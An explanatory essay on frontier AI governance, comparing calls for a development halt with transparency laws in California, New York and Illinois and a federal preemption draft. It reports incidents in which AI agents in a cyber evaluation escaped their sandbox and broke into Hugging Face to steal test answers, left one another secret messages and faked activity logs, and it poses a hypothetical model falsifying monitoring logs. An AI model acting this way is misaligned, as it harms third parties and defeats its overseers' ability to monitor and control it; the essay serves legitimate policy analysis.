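# Governing AI without halting it: transparency of alignment work and limits on military AI

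## The case for halting AI development and the case for governing it instead

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, contracts and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Training one takes an enormous amount of computation, or compute, on specialised chips, so only a few companies do it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Laws often define frontier models by the amount of compute used to train them.

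Developers train a frontier model on vast quantities of text, then train it further by rewarding the answers and actions they want (reinforcement learning). Because they do not write its behaviour directly, they test the model to find out how it behaves. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend, and testing whether it does.

Loss of control is one of the main worries driving the debate over what governments should do about AI. A model that can plan, write software and act over long periods might pursue goals nobody gave it, in ways its makers can't stop. In the worst case, this would lead to human extinction. Recursive self-improvement adds to the worry. AI systems already write much of the code for their successors, and if they come to do most of the research too, capabilities could grow faster than people can check them.

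The other worry is military misuse. This includes autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without human intervention once activated, and decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets while a human formally decides. It also includes the chance that one government uses AI to gain lasting dominance over the rest. Alignment does little to prevent such misuse, because a perfectly aligned system does what its users want. Halting training would not help much either, because armed forces could keep using existing models.

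### What people call a pause

People use the word "pause" for at least four measures. The most familiar is a legal moratorium, or halt, which would generally stop the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not comply. The laboratories did not all stop, and governments did not impose a moratorium.

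Legislators have since written versions of the idea into bills. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. In California, lawmakers introduced Senate Bill 11 (SB 11) on 7 December 2026. It would probably pause only self-improving AI, although the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *RTFB* (2026) as an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) mentions a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, and Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) attributes a temporary pause on recursive self-improvement to State Senator Jerry McNerney. These accounts seem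 to concern the same bill, and if so, SB 11 would allow other kinds of AI development to continue.

A moratorium in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, which is why some people have proposed a treaty. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues. The parties would cap the compute used for training and track AI chips to check each other's compliance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, notes in an essay on restraining AI that the draft aims only to halt progress and assumes that the United States and China both join willingly.

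A company can also stop on its own, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. It first halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and continued with smaller ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for this stop. One was preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety framework, which sets out the severe risks the company tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. The other was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The lawyer Goli Mahdavi told Newsweek, for *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated, got round security controls and compromised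 another company's infrastructure. OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

These were real stops that required sacrifices, but OpenAI alone decided when they began, what they covered and when they ended. In the same month, Anthropic, its closest rival, pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it had no need to pause while its safeguards held, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

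Conditional limits, the fourth measure, let developers advance AI up to a set point and go further only after meeting a safety standard. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move each limit only after a showing of adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can add abilities that perplexity does not register. A conditional limit needs a sound measure of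 capability, and nobody has yet agreed on one.

In September, before Altman and Brockman suggested a pact, the legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois called for an independently verified agreement among companies to pace development until safety research catches up. Scott Wiener's office published the call under the title *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026).

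California's Senate Bill 27 (SB 27), which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on the same day as SB 11, would put conditional limits into law. Frontier developers would publish independently verified monthly reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The state's Office of Emergency Services could then cap the compute used for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay internal deployment (a company's own use of a model) where the model would automate AI research. According to Focal News, these powers would be triggered by a finding that AI is advancing at a pace that could threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Mowshowitz reads the bill as allowing speed limits and even absolute limits on capability.

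Both bills are proposals. The legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, as White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Newsweek reports that a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years if Congress passed it as written.

### The argument for a halt

The case for a halt rests on three premises: safety work moves more slowly than capability work, disclosure alone stops nothing, and some errors may be irreversible.

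The best recent evidence for the premise about speed comes from OpenAI's explanation of its August pause. The company said that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks, and that it had slowed down to meet them. Until then, its monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools. A company has little commercial reason to admit this. The admission shows that capabilities arrived before the safeguards for them. It does not prove that the gap is permanent, and OpenAI evidently thought that weeks were enough to narrow it.

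A transparency requirement makes a developer give specified information to the public, a regulator or an auditor. A developer can comply fully by publishing an accurate account of a model it does not know how to control, and still go on training the next one. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear power and commercial flight, where operators must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. He thinks it reasonable to make it illegal for an AI company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear standards, which is far more than the law now requires.

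Societies have mostly learned to regulate technology from accidents, but that method fails if the accident is irreversible because it created a system that people can no longer stop. Carlsmith writes that if someone accepts that humanity needs restraint to survive some realistic scenarios but opposes restraint anyway, their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

The premises leave open how long a halt should last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that, for people now alive, even a perfectly run slowdown is justified for a few years at most, because people go on dying while they wait for whatever safe superintelligence could do for them. On this view, the case for delay depends on how fast the danger falls during it, however large the danger is at the start. Carlsmith accepts the structure of the argument and applies his own estimates. About 60 million of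 the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, at 0.1 per cent. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both the deaths and this risk, a year of alignment research would have to lower the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to justify a year's delay.

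That standard is easy to meet in the early years, when the easy research remains undone, and harder to meet after a decade. So the argument supports a halt of some years during which alignment research continues. It gives much less support to a halt that forbids such research or ends only with a formal proof of safety. Carlsmith criticises advocates who ask for standards that high.

### The argument for governing instead

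The most developed recent case against a halt from people who take the danger seriously is *Radical Optionality* (2026), by the legal researchers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock. They ask governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well later. They assume that there is a real possibility within ten years of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks it will bring. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will inevitably come under some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build.

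The early steps of Winter and Bullock's plan rely mostly on disclosure. Public disclosure lets academics and civil society examine what companies say, but exposes business secrets. Confidential reporting to an agency can go into more detail, and an agency that has read such reports for several years knows what is normal and whom to call. Winter and Bullock want both kinds of disclosure, then auditors who check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether it follows them, then government testing of models, protection for employees who report dangers, and salaries that attract experts. The burden on companies can be small. They estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

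Winter and Bullock object to acting earlier and harder because, they argue, governments predict technology badly and then find it difficult to change course. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, shows how quickly a rigid rule can become outdated. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency update such definitions, and they favour if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs.

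Enforcement is also a problem, and Carlsmith worries about it more than most people who share his sympathies. Large data centres are easy to find, but better algorithms are harder to detect, and they keep reducing the compute that a given result requires. He cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a little over three halvings, or just over two years, to catch up with a leader who has stopped. A project with a hundredth of the compute would need about four and a half years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a halt because researchers would have less compute for experiments, though AI that does research could speed it up again.

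Developers who ignore a halt gain on those who respect it, and they are likely to be the less careful ones. A company that stops alone also loses ground to the others, which pose the same risk as before. Another fear is that democracies would give up a lead to authoritarian governments. Stopping secret work on algorithms would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

Restarting AI development after a halt is hard too. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's secrets, judge its safety case and keep the secrets from competitors. An international body with Chinese and American staff would have trouble persuading either government that it could keep that government's secrets safe. If states respond by merging their AI projects into one, or by letting the strongest state enforce the rules, they concentrate power in a way that might be as dangerous as what they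 set out to prevent.

### How each side answers

Supporters of a halt reply that imperfect enforcement can still delay AI development for the years that matter most. The supply chain for advanced chips depends at critical points on very few firms, including ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could use this dependence to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building potentially world-ending systems, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

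Carlsmith also questions the assumption that rivals will race whatever happens. That assumption is often expressed as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does. In his example, extinction has a 50 per cent chance if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. Racing makes sense if the rival races, but may not if the rival holds back. If extinction scores 0 and a world order led by one's own country scores 1, racing is worth 0.5 and joint restraint is worth 0.9 times the value one places on a shared order. Restraint is therefore better if that value exceeds about 0.56. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which joint racing and joint restraint are both stable and the outcome depends largely on what each side expects the other to do. The figures are only illustrative,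 and the model fails if one government does not believe in the danger, because that government will race anyway.

Winter and Bullock have a good answer to the complaint that disclosure doesn't stop anything, which is that it was never meant to. A government that wanted to halt training tomorrow would need to know which runs to stop, how to inspect them and when to let them resume, so people who want a halt should support the same preparations. Their answer on timing is weaker. They want governments to act when it becomes clear that regulation is needed, yet they also warn that if capacity-building begins only once the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. If irreversible harm follows soon after clear evidence, that warning applies to imposing limits as much as to building capacity. They leave broader emergency powers out of their plan because they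 reasonably fear that governments might abuse them, but the power to order a stop to a dangerous training run is one of those powers.

They also argued in April 2026 that a treaty against frontier development had no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future. That remains true, but opinion on lesser limits has moved quickly. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 and says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear of clumsy implementation. He also reports that Bullock, reacting to the California bills, finds the past year's progress breathtaking, though an enormous amount of work remains. SB 27 combines the two programmes, with regular reports that build knowledge and a power to impose limits if that knowledge is alarming.

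### The view that both overreact

Many people think neither a halt nor a large new oversight apparatus is warranted. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", in which government enforces existing law and helps industry set voluntary standards. Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness urged the European Union to concentrate on closing its innovation gap with the United States and China. Winter and Bullock disagree with this view but present the historical case for it fairly. Cautious regulation can also kill people, though its victims are harder to see. Strict rules on nuclear power, for example, deprived people of cheap, clean electricity, and the air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

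In 2025, supporters of this view put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a federal budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Dean Ball has defended a milder position, in which private bodies do at least as much of the regulating as government. Such schemes still need a competent public office to license the private regulators.

Winter and Bullock reply that nobody would leave nuclear weapons to the market, and that confidence in a hands-off approach depends on a tacit belief that AI will remain much less important than those weapons. They are right that the disagreement depends on this belief, but their argument will not persuade a sceptic who holds it openly. The events of 2026 matter more to such a sceptic. OpenAI reported that the security measures it adopted after the Hugging Face incident caused great cost and delay to its research, and companies do not usually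 accept such losses over an imaginary hazard. A sceptic can still answer that a break-in by software agents is a familiar kind of security failure, that ordinary law and better engineering may be enough to deal with it, and that it does little to show that AI could cause extinction.

### Four questions for any rule

The labels "halt" and "governance" are a poor guide to what a measure does. OpenAI's pauses stopped work outright, but they bound only one company, for as long as it chose. SB 27 orders no general stop, but it could slow every frontier developer in California. It is more useful to ask of any law, contract or promise whom it binds, what they must disclose or refrain from doing, who checks and with what access, and what happens after a breach.

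## California's frontier AI transparency law and its followers in New York and Illinois

California was the first American state to pass a transparency law for frontier AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain accidents to the state. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to undergo a yearly outside audit, and SB 53 contains neither requirement.

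### Which companies and which risks

The duties depend on two thresholds, one for computing and one for revenue. The act's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to exceed that threshold. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

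Most of what companies must disclose concerns catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
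- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. It excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. SB 53 therefore does not cover lawful military use by the United States, regardless of how many people that use might kill.

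### What an invented developer would have to do

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. It then uses another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the model is now a frontier model. Larkfield had revenue of $2 billion last year, which makes it a large frontier developer.

Larkfield must first write a framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how Larkfield decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches that point, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. Larkfield also has to describe how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The act does not say how strong any safeguard must be. An analysis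 by the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Larkfield must review the framework every year. To prevent quiet changes, the law also requires it to publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification.

Larkfield must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model to customers. The report must include routine details such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. As a large developer, Larkfield must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the report that developers already publish with a new model. It can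 redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Larkfield does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only inside the company, however capable the model is. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The summary covers only the assessments Larkfield has done, so it has less to report if it assesses less. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI warn that when a duty to report depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, companies have a reason to skip it or do it badly. Larkfield's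 framework limits the problem somewhat, because the company must describe how it assesses internal use and then do what it described.

Larkfield must also report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to the weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

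Suppose Larkfield discovers on 1 May that its model has falsified the logs that staff use to monitor it, and its engineers conclude that this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The company has until 16 May to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Larkfield would have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Theft of the model's weights would not be reportable unless someone was physically harmed as a result.

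Only the attorney general can sue over a breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whether the company failed to publish a document, failed to report an incident, made a materially false or misleading statement, or broke its own framework. For Larkfield, $1 million is 0.05 per cent of a year's revenue. If following its framework delayed a release and cost the company 3 per cent of one week's revenue, it would save money by breaking the framework and paying a single fine. The act does not specify how to count violations when a breach goes on for months, so a court might impose more than $1 million. Even so, bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits probably deter a company of this size more than the fine does.

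With revenue of $300 million, Larkfield would only have to publish the routine part of the transparency report, report incidents, and be honest in its statements about catastrophic risk. It would face no fine under the act for neglecting these duties, because the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert group to advise on what should replace it. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and described the report's principles as rooted in "trust but verify". SB 53 cites the report in its opening findings.

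*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Scott Singer and colleagues (2026), sets out the reasoning behind the law. Policymakers face what the study calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, while late rules leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the claims, and what they learn improves the next law. Winter and Bullock similarly argue for disclosure first and heavier rules later.

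SB 53 does much more to support trust than verification. State officials can compare what a company sends them with what it has published, and they can hear from employees, whom the act protects if they report certain dangers. The act does not let officials test a model, order an audit, or stop a training run. The California report supported third-party assessment, but the act only requires large developers to describe how they use third-party assessors.

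Singer and colleagues identify three gaps. California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies, since a state cannot verify claims that no independent party can test. It needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also needs to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. This third gap is particularly difficult for SB 53 to address, because a model that automates research runs inside the company, and the public learns about it only if the company discloses it or releases the model.

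The study still calls the act a critical first step, but much of it concerns choices officials have yet to make, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how to rank incident reports by urgency. Some of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in those choices. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 expert group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, is at OpenAI. Another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Because the people who did most to develop an approach are not its most neutral judges, the gaps they concede are more persuasive than their praise.

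From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions. But only the legislature can change them, so this is weaker than giving an agency the power to do so, as Winter and Bullock favour. A fixed compute threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models as algorithms improve. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass further laws.

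### What New York and Illinois changed

New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in mid-2026. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, both laws have nearly the same definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms as California's. A developer that complies with California's law therefore already meets most of the requirements in the other two states.

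New York shortened the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Larkfield would have to report its falsified logs by 4 May instead of 16 May. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, her office announced a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. That maximum is 0.15 per cent of Larkfield's revenue. Unlike the California and Illinois laws, New York's has no whistleblower clauses.

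Illinois made the larger change by requiring large developers to undergo independent audits. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms that neither California nor New York requires them. An audit partly supplies the verification that SB 53 lacks, because an outsider examines what the company does as well as what it publishes. Illinois also bars its cities from regulating frontier AI, as California does, while the New York law does not address this.

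In *Regulating the Frontier*, a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. He also credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments, which may be the laws' main achievement so far. The California legislature found that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but under SB 53 a large developer that abandons its own framework breaks the law.

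The same fact suggests that the laws at first required little of those companies. CSIS finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did passed. The main exception is the Illinois audit, which advocates had tried and failed to get into the two earlier laws.

All three states define a critical safety incident the same way, as Arnold and Llerena point out. Their laws therefore share the definition's weaknesses, which became obvious in the summer of 2026.

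### The first year in California

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies have complied with SB 53. Developers post their frameworks on their own websites and do not have to file them with the state. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services only has to publish an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

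The first prominent complaint came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The model was OpenAI's first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's framework, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project argued that at that level the framework required special safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

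OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

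The statute excuses a misleading statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for a company that breaks its own framework. If OpenAI thought its framework was unclear, it could have revised the text before the release and published its reasons. But if the text does allow both readings, a breach would be hard to prove. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

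Whoever is right, the dispute exposes a problem with the law's design: the attorney general can enforce a company's promises only if they are precise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called a violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A developer may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

The harder test came in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was evaluating how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safety filters that block such activity in its public products and placed the models in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated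 actions in a matter of hours, according to KQED.

This looks like just the kind of event for which legislators write incident-reporting laws. Yet at the August hearing Jonathan Snow, of the Office of Emergency Services, said that it "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or suffered physical injury, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, which left only the deception clause. Arnold and Llerena take that clause apart piece by piece:

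- **Deception against the developer.** The models had bypassed their restrictions, but in July it was not publicly known whether they had tried to hide this.
- **Outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour.** The break-in happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had apparently not planned for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably met.
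- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, since the incident injured nobody and cost little.

The case for reporting grew stronger after Snow spoke. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much harder to deny. The third condition remained in doubt. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable.

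Arnold and Llerena make the stronger argument. A developer has to report an event to the state only after deciding that it demonstrates greater catastrophic risk, yet officials need the report to judge the risk. The public learned about the attack only because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to disclose it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of these triggered the law either.

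Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report any event that reveals unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or a security failure, even if nobody was harmed. They would let an agency adjust the list of reportable events, and they would give officials investigative powers because a brief summary leaves out most of what matters. In this case, officials would want to know how strong the sandbox was and how, and how quickly, OpenAI noticed the breach. To reduce the reporting burden, companies could report less urgent events periodically. Arnold and Llerena also want states to share what they learn. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, but its sharing clause does not mention the summaries about internal use, which may contain the most important information for national security.

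### What officials did next

In a post on 21 August, OpenAI urged California to strengthen its law by requiring tougher cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents while developers are training and testing models. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, points out that OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it was resisting state rules. Kimura adds that the protections may be needed anyway. Legislators could avoid most of the burden on smaller companies by applying the new duties only above the existing $500 million threshold.

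California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims.

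A court has not yet ruled on these allegations. The state sued for public nuisance over an incident that was too small to report under SB 53. Public nuisance is a much older legal doctrine that does not require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It can also allow a court to order a defendant to stop the harmful conduct, while SB 53 provides only for fines.

Newsom also issued an executive order in September 2026 that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order told agencies to speed up two new laws on auditing. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

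The agencies' recommendations go much further. The governor's office released them on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards itself, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incident and develop verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of self-improving AI. The recommendations would not be binding unless the legislature passed them. AB 1, the audit bill that Bauer-Kahan introduced in December, would enact some of them, and SB 27 would add the limits on compute.

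### Too weak, or one of too many?

Some critics had said from the start that California conceded too much. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The clearest loss was a requirement for annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. An earlier version of the bill included it, with a delay to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final act did not.

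Wiener now says that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have sped up state policy by about two years. It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the attack. A shutdown switch helps only if someone decides to use it, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, well before the attack. Auditors might have noticed that the company's monitoring did not cover all its training runs, so the loss of the audit requirement probably mattered more than the loss of the switch. Two members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate AI.

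Defenders of the narrower law see its limited scope as a strength. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets legislators base later rules on risks that have appeared. That position was reasonable in 2025, but it depends on the government learning about incidents, and the most important incident of the first year did not have to be reported to it.

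Other critics worry more about states passing fifty different laws than about any single law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), a review of a federal proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell, Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state rules. He says a patchwork of rules has proved costly, confusing and self-defeating for other digital technologies.

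This objection is not very convincing as a description of the three existing laws, since they are nearly the same. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, so three large states may end up shaping national policy. OpenAI has endorsed this outcome, calling it "reverse federalism". The objection has more force against the new Californian proposals. A cap on frontier research in the state where much of that research happens would affect the whole country, and voters elsewhere would have had no say.

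### The federal draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Displacing state law with federal law is called preemption. The ten-year ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 included no federal safety duties.

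The draft would probably suspend much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted, although the quoted phrase leaves room for argument. SB 53's framework, for instance, covers how companies develop models, but its transparency report is due only when a company releases one. The act does not apply where Congress preempts it. To avoid duplication, it also allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers comply with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state one, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

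Whether preemption would make people less safe depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal law with audits as demanding as those in Illinois would extend protection to the whole country and give companies a single set of rules. A law that copied the weakest common terms would remove the Illinois audits and keep the flawed definition of an incident. The three-year bar would also stop states from fixing mistakes. California had bills for stronger oversight less than five months after the Hugging Face attack, while Congress has yet to pass a general AI law.

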